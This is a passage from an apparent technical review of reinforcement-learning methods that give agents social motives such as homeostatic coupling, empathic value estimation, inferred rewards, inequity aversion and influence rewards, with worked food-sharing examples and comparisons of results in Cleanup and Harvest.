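In their workshop paper, Yoshida and Man suggest that mutual information could help agents that look after their own needs promote one another's well-being. The example points to a difficulty with using the influence reward this way. A partner at −0.95 still can't move after receiving one item, which raises it only to −0.85. Passing therefore earns no immediate influence reward, so a giver that considers only the next step eats the item itself, even though its partner is closer to starving than it was at −0.75. A coupled giver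 at −0.2 would pass the item in both cases.

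## Sympathy based on what others are inferred to want

Reward weights and inequity penalties require access to the other agents' rewards, and the influence reward is as large for harming another agent as for helping it. Several systems instead have an agent estimate how well another agent is doing, or what it wants, and add the estimate to the agent's own objective. Most of these estimates assume that the other agent resembles the one estimating.

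### Imagining oneself in the other's place

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) builds on standard deep Q-learning, in which a network learns Q(s, a), the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. The highest Q-value in a state, V(s), measures how good it is for the agent to be there. Empathic DQN estimates how well off another agent is by constructing an imaginary state in which the two agents have swapped places and applying the learning agent's own V to it.

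A second network, which chooses the actions, learns to predict

σ(r + γV(s′)) + (1 − σ)γV(s′ with places swapped)

where s′ is the next state and σ is the agent's selfishness. At σ = 1 the agent ignores the other, and at σ = 0 it considers only the other's estimated value.

Both values of V come from the selfish network, so the agent chooses each action as if it will act selfishly from the next step on. This should make it poor at giving help that takes many steps, such as fetching food and carrying it to a partner. The formula also leaves out any reward the other agent receives during the current step.

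In the first of two grid worlds, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays operative, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever is above or to the right harms the other. The episode ends if the robot is harmed, while a harmed cat leaves the room. A selfish robot therefore benefits from harming the cat, because the cat is the only danger to the robot. An empathic robot has learned that being below the cat is dangerous, so it assigns a low value to states in which the cat is below the robot.

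Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps on average, but eventually found ways to survive without harming the cat. A robot with a penalty of 100 for harming the cat also learned not to, but the designer had to anticipate the harm.

In the second world, a robot and a randomly moving human collect nine batteries. An agent's first battery is worth 1.0, and each later one is worth 0.1 less than the one before. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4, while a split of five and four gives the two agents 7.4 in total. Bussmann and colleagues found that rewards were most equal at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1 the robot hoarded batteries, and at σ = 0.25 it collected fewer than the human did.

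These results are averages over five runs, in worlds built to suit the method. The human's batteries lose value at the same rate as the robot's, so the robot correctly assumes that they value batteries alike. Hand-written code also constructs the swapped view, even when the cat is out of the robot's sight. However, one assumption is clearly wrong, because V measures what the robot would collect from the human's position, and a human moving at random will collect less.

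### Inferring rewards from choices

In *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022) object that Empathic DQN assumes both agents have the same goals. They infer the other agent's reward using inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. The other agent follows a fixed policy, and the learner sees its states and actions but not its rewards.

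The learner fits a Q-function that predicts the other agent's actions. Because a Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, subtracting the second part leaves an estimate of the reward:

r̂ = Q̂(s, a) − γV̂(s′)

The learner then trains on a mixture of its own reward and this estimate, with shares b and 1 − b. The share b changes with the situation. After each action, the learner compares the two agents' expected future returns and divides the difference by the largest difference that any of its available actions would have produced. This gives a number ρ between −1 and 1, which is positive if the other agent is better off. The share is

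b = 1 / (1 + e^(−cρ))

where the designer chooses c. The implied reward weight, (1 − b)/b, is e^(−cρ). At c = 2, it is 0.14 when the other agent is much better off, 1 when the two are level and 7.4 when the other is much worse off. Like inequity aversion, this depends on who is ahead, but the weight never becomes negative, so the learner never gains from the other's losses. The aim is to stop it from sacrificing itself when an action would greatly benefit the other agent and badly harm the learner, as when a predator eats its prey.

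Senadeera and colleagues tested this in one setting where the agents could harm each other and another where the second agent needed help. The learner avoided harm and helped without doing much worse at its own task.

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. An agent that walks from A to B may be seeking B or avoiding A. The scale of a reward is also hard to infer from behaviour, because doubling all of an agent's rewards leaves its best policy unchanged. The sympathetic learner therefore rescales the inferred rewards so that their absolute values add up to the same total as its own. If it values apples and coins at 1 each and the other agent values only apples, it sets the other's value for apples at 2. The method allows the two agents to want different things but assumes that they care equally strongly overall.

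In *Empathetic Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, 2022), empathy differs from sympathy in that an empathetic agent projects the other's state onto itself and observes its own response. *EMOTE*, a later paper by Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, adds this projection to inverse reinforcement learning. The method assumes that the agents are analogous, meaning that for everything one values, the other values something about equally. For example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand another person's enjoyment of liquorice by imagining that it is chocolate.

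EMOTE does this with an "imagination network", which changes the other agent's state into one where the learner would choose the same action as the other agent. If the other agent heads for red pellets and the learner prefers green ones, the network can turn the red pellets green. The learner's own Q-function then assigns values to the changed state, and the learner recovers the other's reward from these Q-values with the same subtraction as before. Training penalises both wrong predictions of the other agent's action and changes to the state, so the network should change only what is needed to predict the action.

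In one test, two other agents each collected pellets of their own colour. The learner could take a shortcut to its own pellets by stepping on theirs, which left fewer for them. In four other tests, the learner could open a door for another agent or had to deal with one that could harm it. Senadeera and colleagues report that their method estimated rewards more consistently than other inverse methods. They also report that people can inspect the states it imagines to see what the learner has matched with what.

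EMOTE arrives at a single, consistent answer largely because it allows only rewards that resemble the learner's own, and that answer can still be wrong. For example, if the other agent likes liquorice only a little but always heads for it, EMOTE will overestimate how much the agent enjoys it.

### Scoring others' experiences with one's own reward model

Mohamed and colleagues ran the most extensive test of cooperation without access to others' rewards. Each agent applies a model of its own reward to what another agent observes and does, to predict the reward it would have received in the other's place. This prediction replaces the other's true reward in a standard social preference. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, this method doesn't require the other agent to choose well, because the model evaluates what happened to that agent.

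An agent that only cleans would soon have no recent examples of eating an apple, so each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded steps and keeps training on them. The social term stays off for the first 20,000 steps while the network learns.

During training, each agent receives all of the others' observations and actions, but not their rewards. In the main experiments, all agents have the same reward function and each observation is centred on the agent it belongs to, so a network trained on one agent's observations works on another's. The method therefore needs others' observations instead of their rewards, and the observations may be just as hard to get outside a simulator.

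An agent's estimate of what others want can enter learning through its reward, as with the other motives, or through the policy update, which makes an action more likely if things went better than expected. In the second case, the agent also estimates how much better or worse than expected things went for the others, and adds this to the score of its own action. Its reward doesn't change, so this is a social motive but not strictly an intrinsic social reward.

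Mohamed and colleagues used Cleanup with five agents, Harvest with seven, and a game called Escape Room. In the five-agent version of Escape Room, three agents must pull a lever at the same time, each taking a penalty of 1, to open a door that gives a reward of 10 to every agent standing at it. The highest possible total reward is 17. The baselines were selfish agents using the same learning algorithm and agents with social preferences that saw the others' true rewards. Each result is an average over eight runs that were not used for tuning.

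The table gives average collective return, with the poorest agent's return in brackets for the two grid games. A benevolent agent gains when the others' average income rises. The inequity-averse agents in the last row also use the estimate of future income described earlier.

| Preference | Others' rewards | Escape Room | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Not used | −0.3 | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
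| Benevolent | True | 17.0 | 1530 (0) | 657 (1) |
| Benevolent | Estimated, in the reward | 0.0 | 1512 (0) | −1604 (−522) |
| Benevolent | Estimated, in the policy update | 15.7 | 1286 (83) | 416 (9) |
| Inequity-averse | True | 17.0 | 964 (96) | −1935 (−771) |
| Inequity-averse | Estimated, in the reward | 17.0 | 1353 (252) | 271 (0) |

The best test of the estimates is to compare the two benevolent groups whose reward includes the social term, because they differ mainly in whether they use the other agents' true or estimated rewards. In Cleanup, the two groups earned almost the same, and each left one agent with nothing. Agents therefore didn't need the true rewards there, but using estimates didn't make the outcome any fairer.

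Other rows differ in more than one way. The benevolent agents that used estimates in the policy update shared returns more equally than those with true rewards, but the agents that used estimates in the reward did not, so the improvement probably comes from where the estimates are used. The inequity-averse agents with estimates did better in Cleanup than those with true rewards, but they also had an estimate of future income, which roughly doubled their collective return. Without it, they would have earned about 700, less than the 964 earned by the agents with true rewards.

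Escape Room shows a limit of learning from one's own experience. An agent that has never gone through the door has received no reward that would teach it the door's value, so it assigns no value to another agent's escape. No agent learned to escape in the benevolent group whose reward included these estimates. An estimate of future returns can get learning started, because it distinguishes better positions from worse ones before any agent has collected the reward of 10.

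Even in groups that reached a total of 17, the same three agents pulled the lever every time, losing 1 each per episode, while the other two got 10 each. Mohamed and colleagues added a running record of everyone's estimated returns and used it to reduce an agent's reward if it had been ahead over many episodes. With inequity-averse agents, the job of pulling the lever then moved around the group and the poorest agent averaged 1.27, but the total fell to about 13. The agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was, so often too many or too few pulled the lever.

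The case for estimated rewards is weakest in Harvest. The reward network was less reliable there, partly because the fine of 50 dominated its training. Selfish agents whose own reward was rescaled, with no information about the others, earned 302 as a group, and their poorest agent got 31. Benevolent agents that used estimated rewards in the policy update earned 416 as a group, but the confidence intervals overlap, and their poorest agent got only 9. Some of their advantage over the ordinary selfish agents may therefore not come from concern for others.

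### Sharing rewards with agents that help

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) also use the word empathy in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*. In their method, LASE, an agent estimates how much another agent's action helped it, rather than what the other agent wants, and gives the other agent a share of its own reward in return.

The agent predicts how likely the other agent was to take each action and uses these probabilities to calculate its own expected return. It then gives the other agent a share of its reward. This share is the amount by which the return from the actual action exceeded the expected return, divided by the difference between the best and worst returns the other agent could have caused. With more than two players, the share is also divided by the number of other players. If the action was worse than average, the share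 is zero. Gifts don't change the group's total reward, because the giver loses what the receiver gains.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the introduction, suppose an agent cooperates and expects its partner to cooperate with probability p. The agent gets 3 if the partner cooperates and 0 if not, so its expected reward is 3p. If the partner does cooperate, the share of the agent's reward that goes to the partner is (3 − 3p)/3, or 1 − p. The partner receives half the reward if it seemed equally likely to cooperate or not, a tenth if it seemed 90% likely to cooperate, and nothing if its cooperation seemed certain. The share is therefore larger when help is less expected, much as the influence reward is larger for surprising actions.

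LASE predicts the other agent's action by converting its own observation into a guess at what the other agent sees, then applying a policy trained on its own extrinsic reward. This is again a form of projection, though training adjusts the guessed observation to fit what the other agent actually does. If the policy keeps predicting selfish play, LASE will keep giving gifts to a cooperative partner because the partner will still seem more generous than expected.

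Kong and colleagues analyzed repeated two-player games and found that LASE agents always cooperate in Stag Hunt and more than half the time in Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. They also tested LASE in four grid games, including Cleanup, and reported that it improved group cooperation without making returns less fair.

*Reaching Cooperation using Emerging Empathy and Counter-empathy* (Chen and Wang, 2019) also changes the weight an agent puts on another's reward over time, but its method requires that reward to be visible. The weight is 1 minus twice the typical difference between the two agents' recent rewards, where the difference is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents with similar recent rewards come to value each other's rewards. If one has just received 1 and the other 0, the weight is −1, so the richer agent gains when the poorer one does badly, which is almost the opposite of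 sympathy for an agent in need.

### When the other agent wants something else

Suppose a giver has an apple and a nut, and must keep one and pass the other to its partner. The giver gets a reward of 1 from an apple and 0 from a nut. The partner's rewards are the reverse, but the giver assumes that they match its own.

| | Giver's reward | Partner's reward as the giver estimates it | Partner's actual reward |
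|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the apple, pass the nut | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep the nut, pass the apple | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the giver weights its partner's estimated reward by η, keeping the apple is worth 1 to the giver and passing it is worth η. When η is below 1, the giver keeps the apple, and both agents happen to get what they like. When η is above 1, the giver cares enough about its partner to act on the mistaken estimate, so it passes the apple and both get nothing.

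Inverse reinforcement learning can correct this if the giver has watched its partner choose nuts over apples. Keeping the apple is then worth 1 + η and passing it is worth 0, so the giver makes the right choice at any positive weight. But the partner would choose nuts every time whether they were worth 1 or 0.1 to it. Suppose a giver with η = 1 must give up 0.5 of its own reward to deliver a nut. It will do so if it thinks the nut is worth 1 to its partner, even if the true value is only 0.1.

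Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that agents can find different things rewarding. A robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not, and two people can disagree over whether a food is delicious or disgusting. They suggest combining their method with inverse reinforcement learning, or letting the other agent signal when it has suffered a large loss, so that the learner can discover where its empathy goes wrong.

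Mohamed and colleagues tried a milder version in Cleanup. Two of the five agents got a reward of 2 per apple instead of 1, but every agent still valued the others' apples at its own reward per apple. The agents still cooperated. With benevolent agents, the poorest agent's return was 101 when they used estimated rewards and 1 when they used true rewards. With inequity-averse agents, it was 224 with estimated rewards and 117 with true rewards.

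But this experiment couldn't show whether projection misleads agents, because even those that saw the true rewards didn't act on the difference. In every group, the agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and ended up with about twice the return. Mohamed and colleagues point out that a real test needs a preference that makes agents act on the difference when they can see it, such as a strong guilt penalty. Agents that want different things would also help, since all five wanted apples.

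### The single item of food

In the example of the two hungry agents, the partner has no actions, so its behaviour gives the giver no evidence about what it wants. The two methods based on inverse reinforcement learning could use only an estimate formed elsewhere. Under LASE, the partner earns no gift because it can't help or harm the giver. Even if it did, the gift would be a share of the reward for eating, which would leave the partner just as hungry.

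A giver with a model of its own reward has learned that eating an item brings 1, so it infers that the item would bring its partner 1 as well. This is correct, but the giver learns only what it would have known from seeing the partner's reward. As before, it passes the item only if its reward weight is above 1 or its guilt is above 1/2, however hungry the partner is, because it has inferred the partner's reward but not how much the partner needs the item.

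If rewards diminish as they do for the batteries, income can serve as a rough sign of need. The giver has eaten one item, so a second is worth 0.9 to it, while the partner's first would be worth 1.0. Suppose the giver uses Empathic DQN with σ = 0.5, and the partner eats one step after receiving the item, so that the swapped state still contains it. Eating is worth 0.45 to the giver and passing about 0.495, so it passes. If the partner had eaten the earlier item instead, eating would be worth 0.5 and passing about 0.45, so the giver would eat, even if both agents' energy levels were the same as before and the partner was still much hungrier.

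To respond to need, the giver also has to infer the partner's energy. A giver at −0.2 that projects its own hunger gains 0.03 from eating and estimates the same gain for its partner. With a weight of 0.5, passing then seems to be worth 0.015, so the giver eats. If it correctly estimated its partner's energy at −0.6, it would pass, as the coupled giver did. A giver that always uses its own energy as the estimate of its partner's won't pass food at any weight below 1, unless it is so full that eating would raise its own drive. Yoshida and Man's self-decoder avoids this mistake by estimating the partner's energy from the partner's expression.

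## What homeostatic coupling adds to a weight on another's reward

In Yoshida and Man's experiments, homeostatic coupling is a reward weight rather than a different kind of motive. At a weight of 0.5, a coupled giver passes food to a hungry partner, while a giver with the same weight on its partner's apples eats the food itself. The two behave differently because the weight multiplies a different quantity in each.

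### The coupled reward as a weighted sum

A homeostatic agent's reward is β times the fall in its drive. Coupling replaces that drive with D_self + w × D_partner. If D is a drive before a step and D′ the same drive after it, the coupled reward is

β[(D_self + w D_partner) − (D′_self + w D′_partner)]

= β(D_self − D′_self) + w × β(D_partner − D′_partner)

The first term is the agent's own homeostatic reward, and the second is w times the reward that the partner gets, or would get if it were a homeostatic agent with the same β. This is the usual weighted sum with η = w. It holds at every step and for any shape of drive, so a learning algorithm that receives only the total can't distinguish coupling from a weight on the partner's reward. In their workshop paper, Yoshida and Man describe coupling as a term in the individual's reward function.

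Their experiments therefore show that agents help when the partner's homeostatic reward counts towards their own, but not that coupling works better than other social rewards. None of the four conditions weights a different measure of how the partner is doing, such as the number of items it has eaten.

The derivation requires adding the two drives. Keramati and Gutkin instead combine the needs of a single body by raising each distance from a set point to a power n, adding the results and taking the m-th root, with n > m > 1. A strong need then makes satisfying a different one less rewarding, which fits evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

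Suppose a designer put the partner's energy under the same root as the giver's, with n = 4, m = 2 and a weight of 0.5 on the partner's term. Passing an item to a partner at −0.6 would then be worth 0.076 to a giver at −0.2 but only 0.025 to a giver at −0.8. In the additive version, which Yoshida and Man use, it is worth 0.055 to both. No fixed weight on the partner's reward could reproduce the drop from 0.076 to 0.025, so coupling under a shared root would be a different motive.

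A weight and coupling can also reward a giver differently if the partner's reward doesn't match what happens to its body. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, an animal's reward depends on its estimate, based on taste, of how much a food or drink will reduce its drive. They use this to explain why thirsty animals learned to work for water in the mouth but not for water delivered directly to the stomach, although both relieved thirst. They also suggest that animals seek saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste makes them overestimate its benefit. A giver that weights such an animal's reward would gain from passing it saccharin, while a giver coupled to its energy would gain nothing. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, an agent's reward follows its actual energy, so this difference can't arise.

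### Why the coupled giver stops, and why it starts so early

The partner's homeostatic reward shrinks to zero as the partner approaches its set point, which limits how much a coupled giver will sacrifice. If food keeps arriving and neither agent burns energy, a coupled giver at −0.2 with a very large weight of 10 passes six items, which bring the partner from −0.6 to 0. Passing a seventh would raise the partner's drive by 0.01 and leave the giver 0.1 worse off, so the giver eats it. A giver that instead put a weight of 10 on the number of items its partner eats would never eat.

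With a set point, even a very small weight on the partner's reward can also produce some help. Once the giver is at its own set point, eating another item would raise its drive, so passing the item to a hungry partner is better for it at any positive w. If reward instead counts items eaten, a giver with a small weight never reaches a point where passing is better, because eating one more item is always worth 1 to it.

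A giver that is still hungry passes food at a weight of 0.5 because the drive is the squared distance from the set point. Squaring makes an item worth more to the hungrier partner, so a weight of about 0.27 is enough. If the drive were the plain distance from the same set point, an item would lower it by 0.1 for either agent, as long as the agent was at least 0.1 short. A hungry giver would then pass the item only if the weight were above 1, the same threshold as for apples. At a lower weight, it would eat two items, reach its set point and only then start to help.

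Neither property requires a body. In Bussmann and colleagues' battery game, each additional battery is worth less to an agent than the one before. An agent with one battery would give the next to an agent with none if its weight on the other's reward were above 0.9. If the value of batteries fell more steeply, a lower weight would be enough.

A weight on any satiating reward would therefore do much the same, provided the reward also falls as the partner gets hungrier. Suppose a designer rewarded the giver more for feeding a hungrier partner but did not penalize it as the partner's hunger grew. In the corridor, the partner needs food equally often whether the giver keeps it hungry or nearly full, so the giver would do best to keep it hungry. It would receive 0.11w per delivery by feeding the partner each time the partner reached −0.6, but only 0.01w by feeding it each time it reached −0.1.

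The fall in drive doesn't create this incentive. When the partner sinks from −0.5 to −0.6, the giver loses 0.11w, and it gains the same amount by bringing the partner back to −0.5, so the cycle yields no net reward without discounting. With discounting, the giver does better if it keeps the partner's drive low throughout, as the sum over a whole episode showed.

### Need against income

Inequity aversion and target angles compare what agents have received, which in some worlds is as good as comparing their needs. If two agents start with the same energy, burn it at the same rate and eat the same kind of food, the difference in their energy is always 0.1 times the difference in the number of items eaten, so an agent that equalises the number of items eaten also equalises hunger.

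Comparing meals fails when energy changes for reasons other than eating. In the example of the two hungry agents, the giver has eaten only one more item than its partner but has 0.4 more energy. Accidents in the two-dimensional field show the problem more clearly. An accident takes an agent's energy from its set point to −0.7 without changing how much it has eaten, so a partner that compares meals has no new reason to help. If the partner is instead coupled with w = 0.5, its combined drive rises by 0.245 at once, and bringing food is the way to reduce it.

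The fading income traces used by Hughes and colleagues are more like a bodily state, because the effect of a meal wears off, but they decay towards zero and so can't represent a growing deficit. At the decay rate from the inequity section, an agent that ate five items a hundred steps ago has practically the same trace as one that has never eaten, although those meals gave it 0.5 more energy.

A simulation of livestock herders suggests how much this distinction can matter. *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) models two kinds of transfer among the Maasai of East Africa. In need-based transfers, a herder asks for animals when in need, and the partner gives them if the partner has enough to spare. In account-keeping transfers, the recipient of a gift owes a debt to the giver.

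Each simulated herder started with 70 animals and needed at least 64. Herds grew by 3.4% a year on average, with occasional losses to drought or disease. Under both rules, herders asked for help only when their herd fell below 64. A need-based partner gave what the other asked for, as long as its own herd stayed at 64 or above. An account-keeping partner also refused if an earlier debt remained, and never gave more than a set amount of credit.

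Herds survived longer with need-based transfers. Wealth was also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.42, compared with 0.52 for account-keeping and 0.58 without transfers. The advantage was clearest when a loss took 20–30% of a herd. It disappeared when losses were so mild that every herd survived or so severe that none did, and it depended on partners giving at least 80% of the time when they could.

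Aktipis and colleagues think account-keeping can work well when needs are predictable, as when one partner always runs short on Tuesdays and the other on Fridays. Need-based giving works better when nobody knows who will be short next. The herders in their simulation follow fixed rules and learn nothing, so the results are evidence for need-based giving as a rule. The simulation does not test whether coupled agents would learn such a rule in that world.

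### Sanyal's hand-built controller

Sanyal tested coupling without any learning. His controller imagines the results of possible action sequences and picks the one with the best predicted internal state. An agent's energy runs from 0 to 1, and its distress is the amount by which its energy falls short of a set point. The giver's coupled distress is its own distress plus w times its partner's. The planner adds up the following score over the steps it imagines:

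2.0 × valence − 1.2 × arousal − 0.8 × salience − 0.4 × body-budget error

Valence represents how good or bad the agent's state is, arousal how agitated it is, and salience the lingering effect of earlier signals. The controller computes valence and arousal from coupled distress and from errors in predicting the agent's own energy.

In the simpler of two tasks, a giver with energy 0.55 holds one item of food, and its passive partner has energy 0.20. If the giver eats the food, it ends at 0.79 and its partner at 0.19. If it passes the food, it ends at 0.54 and its partner at 0.44. Sanyal calculated that the best choice switches from eating to passing when w reaches about 0.91, and the controller passed the food in a run with w set to 0.95.

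Distress here grows linearly with the shortfall, and the item adds the same energy to either agent, so the plain-distance version of the example would suggest a threshold near 1. But the other terms matter too. This table gives the contribution of each to the score for passing minus the score for eating, with salience contributing nothing.

| | Valence | Arousal | Body-budget error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
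| No coupling | −0.500 | +0.150 | −0.050 | −0.400 |
| w = 0.95 | −0.100 | +0.208 | −0.031 | +0.077 |

Passing food scores worse than eating it on valence and body-budget error, even with coupling. But coupling makes these losses small enough for passing's advantage in arousal to outweigh them.

The second task is a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right end and a hazard between them. An uncoupled giver fetched the food, ate it and then stayed idle. A coupled giver carried the food past the hazard and handed it over at step 9 of 18. It finished with an energy of 0.605 instead of 0.745, and its partner finished with 0.27 instead of 0.02. Sanyal counts this as a rescue because the partner's energy rose above its starting level, although it did not return to the set point.

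He then damaged the controller. Switching off the coupling ended all helping in both tasks, and so did replacing the partner's energy with an incorrect value. A sham lesion, which left the coupling intact, changed nothing. Switching off the coupling was bound to end helping, because the partner's state could affect the score only through the coupling. The test with the incorrect value is more informative because it shows that helping depended on an accurate signal and not just on an extra number in the controller.

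Coupling did not always lead to a rescue. When metabolic costs were low, the giver helped at every tested w from 0.25 to 1, though its own losses rose sharply at 1. At medium and high costs, it never delivered the food at any of these weights. Sanyal varied the energy used to stay alive, the energy used to move and the nutritional value of food together, so it is unclear which of them prevented the rescue. The results from Yoshida and Man's corridor may therefore depend on its conditions, where food is unlimited and a delivery uses very little of the giver's energy.

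Sanyal repeated each condition with 64 random seeds and got identical behaviour every time, because nothing in these tasks is random. The 64 runs therefore count as one run, and a helping rate of 100% means that the giver helped in that run.

### Is it a relabelled social bonus?

Sanyal argues that his coupling is more than a social bonus under another name. A bonus would add a term for the partner's welfare to the planner's score, and he says that his planner scores only the giver's own predicted state. But he implements body-budget error, one of the four quantities in the score, as coupled distress. Its contribution is therefore

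−0.4 × (d_self + w d_partner) = −0.4 d_self − 0.4w d_partner

where d is distress. The last term is a penalty for the partner's distress, with a weight of 0.38 at w = 0.95. This is the kind of term that he says he left out, and calling the sum the giver's own body-budget error doesn't change what the planner maximises.

The lesions can't distinguish homeostatic coupling from an explicit bonus for the partner's welfare. If the controller had such a bonus, setting it to zero would also end the helping, and calculating it from an incorrect energy level might too.

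Sanyal replies that the partner's distress enters earlier than a bonus would. It changes how the giver regulates its own energy before the planner evaluates any action, and it also affects the score through valence and arousal. His equations support this. Coupled distress lowers the energy that the controller predicts for itself, and the controller uses the gap between predicted and actual energy to correct its estimate of its current energy. If both adjustment rates are positive, a hungry partner makes the giver overestimate its own energy, whereas a bonus added to the final score would not change that estimate.

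So the controller isn't equivalent to one with a simple bonus, and the two might make different choices even when the partner can't be helped. But Sanyal compared his coupled controller only with uncoupled and damaged versions. To test whether the route matters for behaviour, he would need to tune a controller with an explicit bonus to switch from eating to passing at the same point, then look for situations where the two choose differently. His reply also doesn't apply to Yoshida and Man's agents, because their coupling affects only the reward, where it is exactly a weight.

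### Coupling in both directions

In the two-dimensional field, each agent's drive includes the other's hunger but not the other's concern. A designer could go further and let each agent's drive include the other's whole coupled drive. If d is the drive from an agent's own hunger, the two coupled drives are

D₁ = d₁ + wD₂

D₂ = d₂ + wD₁

Putting the second equation into the first gives D₁ = d₁ + wd₂ + w²D₁, and therefore

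D₁ = (d₁ + wd₂) / (1 − w²)

The numerator is the ordinary coupled drive. At w = 0.5 the denominator is 0.75, which makes every reward a third larger. In the example, the reward for eating rises from 0.03 to 0.04 and the reward for passing from 0.055 to about 0.073, so the giver makes the same choice. For two agents with w below 1, mutual coupling has the same effect as a larger β.

Economists have studied such loops for decades. Vásquez and Weretka (2020), in *Affective empathy in non-cooperative games*, use "affective empathy" for games in which each player's utility depends on the utilities other players actually reach. Yoshida and Man use the same term for a drive that avoids the loop because it depends on the partner's bodily state alone.

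At w = 1, the equations for the loop have no solution unless both agents are at their set points, and above 1 the solution has the wrong sign. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) gives an example with a weight of 2, in which both people's utilities rise when either loses something they both enjoy. For coupled drives, the same formula would reward both agents for starving. But repeated adjustments would never reach this solution, because if one person's utility falls by 1, the other's falls by 2, the first person's falls by another 4, and so on without end.

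Larger groups reach this limit at smaller weights. If each of N agents puts weight w on the coupled drive of every other agent, the loop settles only when w(N − 1) is less than 1. For five agents, w must be below 0.25. The value of 0.5 that Yoshida and Man chose would be too large for three agents. This is a simple case of the dominant-diagonal condition that *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) uses to study such systems.

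With more than two agents, mutual coupling also changes the trade-off between an agent's own hunger and another's. For N agents, the effective weight on another agent's hunger becomes w / (1 − (N − 2)w). With five agents and w = 0.2, it rises from 0.2 to 0.5 because each agent responds to another's hunger both directly and through the concern of the remaining three.

Ray and Vohra prove that in well-behaved loops, if players affect one another only through their utilities, every equilibrium is Pareto optimal, whether the players like or dislike each other. Pareto optimal means that no other outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The result doesn't cover food sharing, because the giver's action feeds the partner directly, and Ray and Vohra show that the prisoner's dilemma can't meet their conditions either. Mutual coupling therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will escape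 a social dilemma.

### The single item of food, motive by motive

The table gives the answers for the example of the two hungry agents. The thresholds can't be ranked because the weights multiply different quantities. The last column shows whether the giver's choice can depend on the partner's current hunger if the items eaten stay the same.

| Motive | Giver passes the item if | Depends on partner's current hunger |
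|---|---|---|
| No social term | Never | No |
| Coupling, partner's energy known | w is above about 0.27 | Yes |
| Coupling, partner equally likely to be at 0 or −0.6 | w is above 0.6 | No |
| Mutual coupling, two agents | w is between about 0.27 and 1 | Yes |
| Weight on partner's reward | η is above 1 | No |
| Target angle of 45° | The penalty for being 45° off target is above 1 | No |
| Inequity aversion, total payoffs | β is above 0.5 | No |
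| Inequity aversion, traces with λ = 0.9 and no envy | β is above about 0.06 | No |
| Influence reward | Never, because the partner has no actions | No |
| Partner's reward estimated from giver's own | The weight is above 1, or guilt is above 0.5 | No |
| Empathic DQN, each item worth 0.1 less than the last | Selfishness σ is below about 0.52 | No |
| Coupling, giver assumes partner is as hungry as itself | w is above 1 | No |
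| Sharing reward with agents that help (LASE) | Never, because the partner can't help | No |

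## Where results in sequential social dilemmas agree and differ

The food-sharing example shows what each motive makes a giver prefer. Experiments in Cleanup and Harvest test whether groups of agents learn to act on that preference, and the latest comparison changes the earlier ranking. In 2018, Jaques and colleagues compared three versions of the influence reward with selfish agents and inequity aversion. In 2026, Mohamed and colleagues left out the influence reward but tested two ways of weighting others' rewards. The table gives collective return in each study.

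| Motive | Cleanup, 2018 | Harvest, 2018 | Cleanup, 2026 | Harvest, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 | 248 | 211 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 | 964 | −1,935 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 | | |
| Influence, messages | 166 | 951 | | |
| Influence, learned model of others | 392 | 588 | | |
| Benevolence (others' average income) | | | 1,530 | 657 |
| Weights set by an SVO angle | | | 1,405 | 744 |

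Scores are comparable only within a column, because the studies used different maps and learning algorithms, and the later Harvest had seven agents instead of five. In Harvest, inequity aversion beat selfish learning in 2018 but came last in 2026. In both 2026 columns, agents that put some weight on others' rewards had the highest totals.

### How far to trust the rankings

In the 2018 columns, no version of the influence reward beats inequity aversion in both games. The learned-model version has the highest score in Cleanup but scores below inequity aversion in Harvest, while the other two versions beat inequity aversion in Harvest but score below it in Cleanup.

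Jaques and colleagues took the two scores for inequity-averse agents from Hughes and colleagues, who had tuned and trained those agents separately. The gap between 392 and 275 in Cleanup could therefore come from differences in training as easily as in motive.

Each of the other 2018 scores comes from the best setting in a random search, with five runs per setting. The best of many noisy results tends to be too high, and influence had more settings to search, including the number of influencers and the weight on influence. Jaques and colleagues also looked at the five best settings for each method, and influence still scored higher than the groups without it, but that check did not include inequity aversion.

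Dropping the Harvest runs with an idle agent probably lowered the scores, but it may also have left fewer than five runs in some averages.

The 2026 comparison by Mohamed and colleagues is more careful. They trained every group themselves, chose the settings on three runs and measured the results on eight new ones. Their Harvest results still have weaknesses. They chose the general training settings for Harvest, such as the learning rate, using only selfish agents, which may have put the other agents at a disadvantage. They also tried only 40 candidate settings in Harvest, compared with 108 in Cleanup.

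Training was also short, at 5 million steps. In the basic influence experiments, Jaques and colleagues took about 140 million steps just to raise the weight on influence to its full value. Perolat and colleagues found that selfish groups in a similar orchard first get worse and later recover, so longer training could change the ranking.

In a third comparison, Kong and colleagues tested LASE, their method for sharing rewards with helpful agents, against inequity-averse agents and agents trained with the influence reward. In Cleanup, the influence reward hardly improved collective return, although one version of it had scored highest in 2018.

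The two versions of Cleanup differ. Kong and colleagues put four agents on an 8-by-8 grid, removed all the beams and made agents walk onto waste to clean it. In the run that Jaques and colleagues describe, the influencer gained influence by revealing apples that other agents couldn't see. An influencer has less to reveal on a small map, which may be why influence did so little in Kong and colleagues' version.

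Each of the three papers also introduces a method, and researchers have the most reason to tune their own method well. To settle the ranking, an independent group would need to run influence, inequity aversion and reward weights with the same code and equal tuning.

### Selfish learners, information and motives

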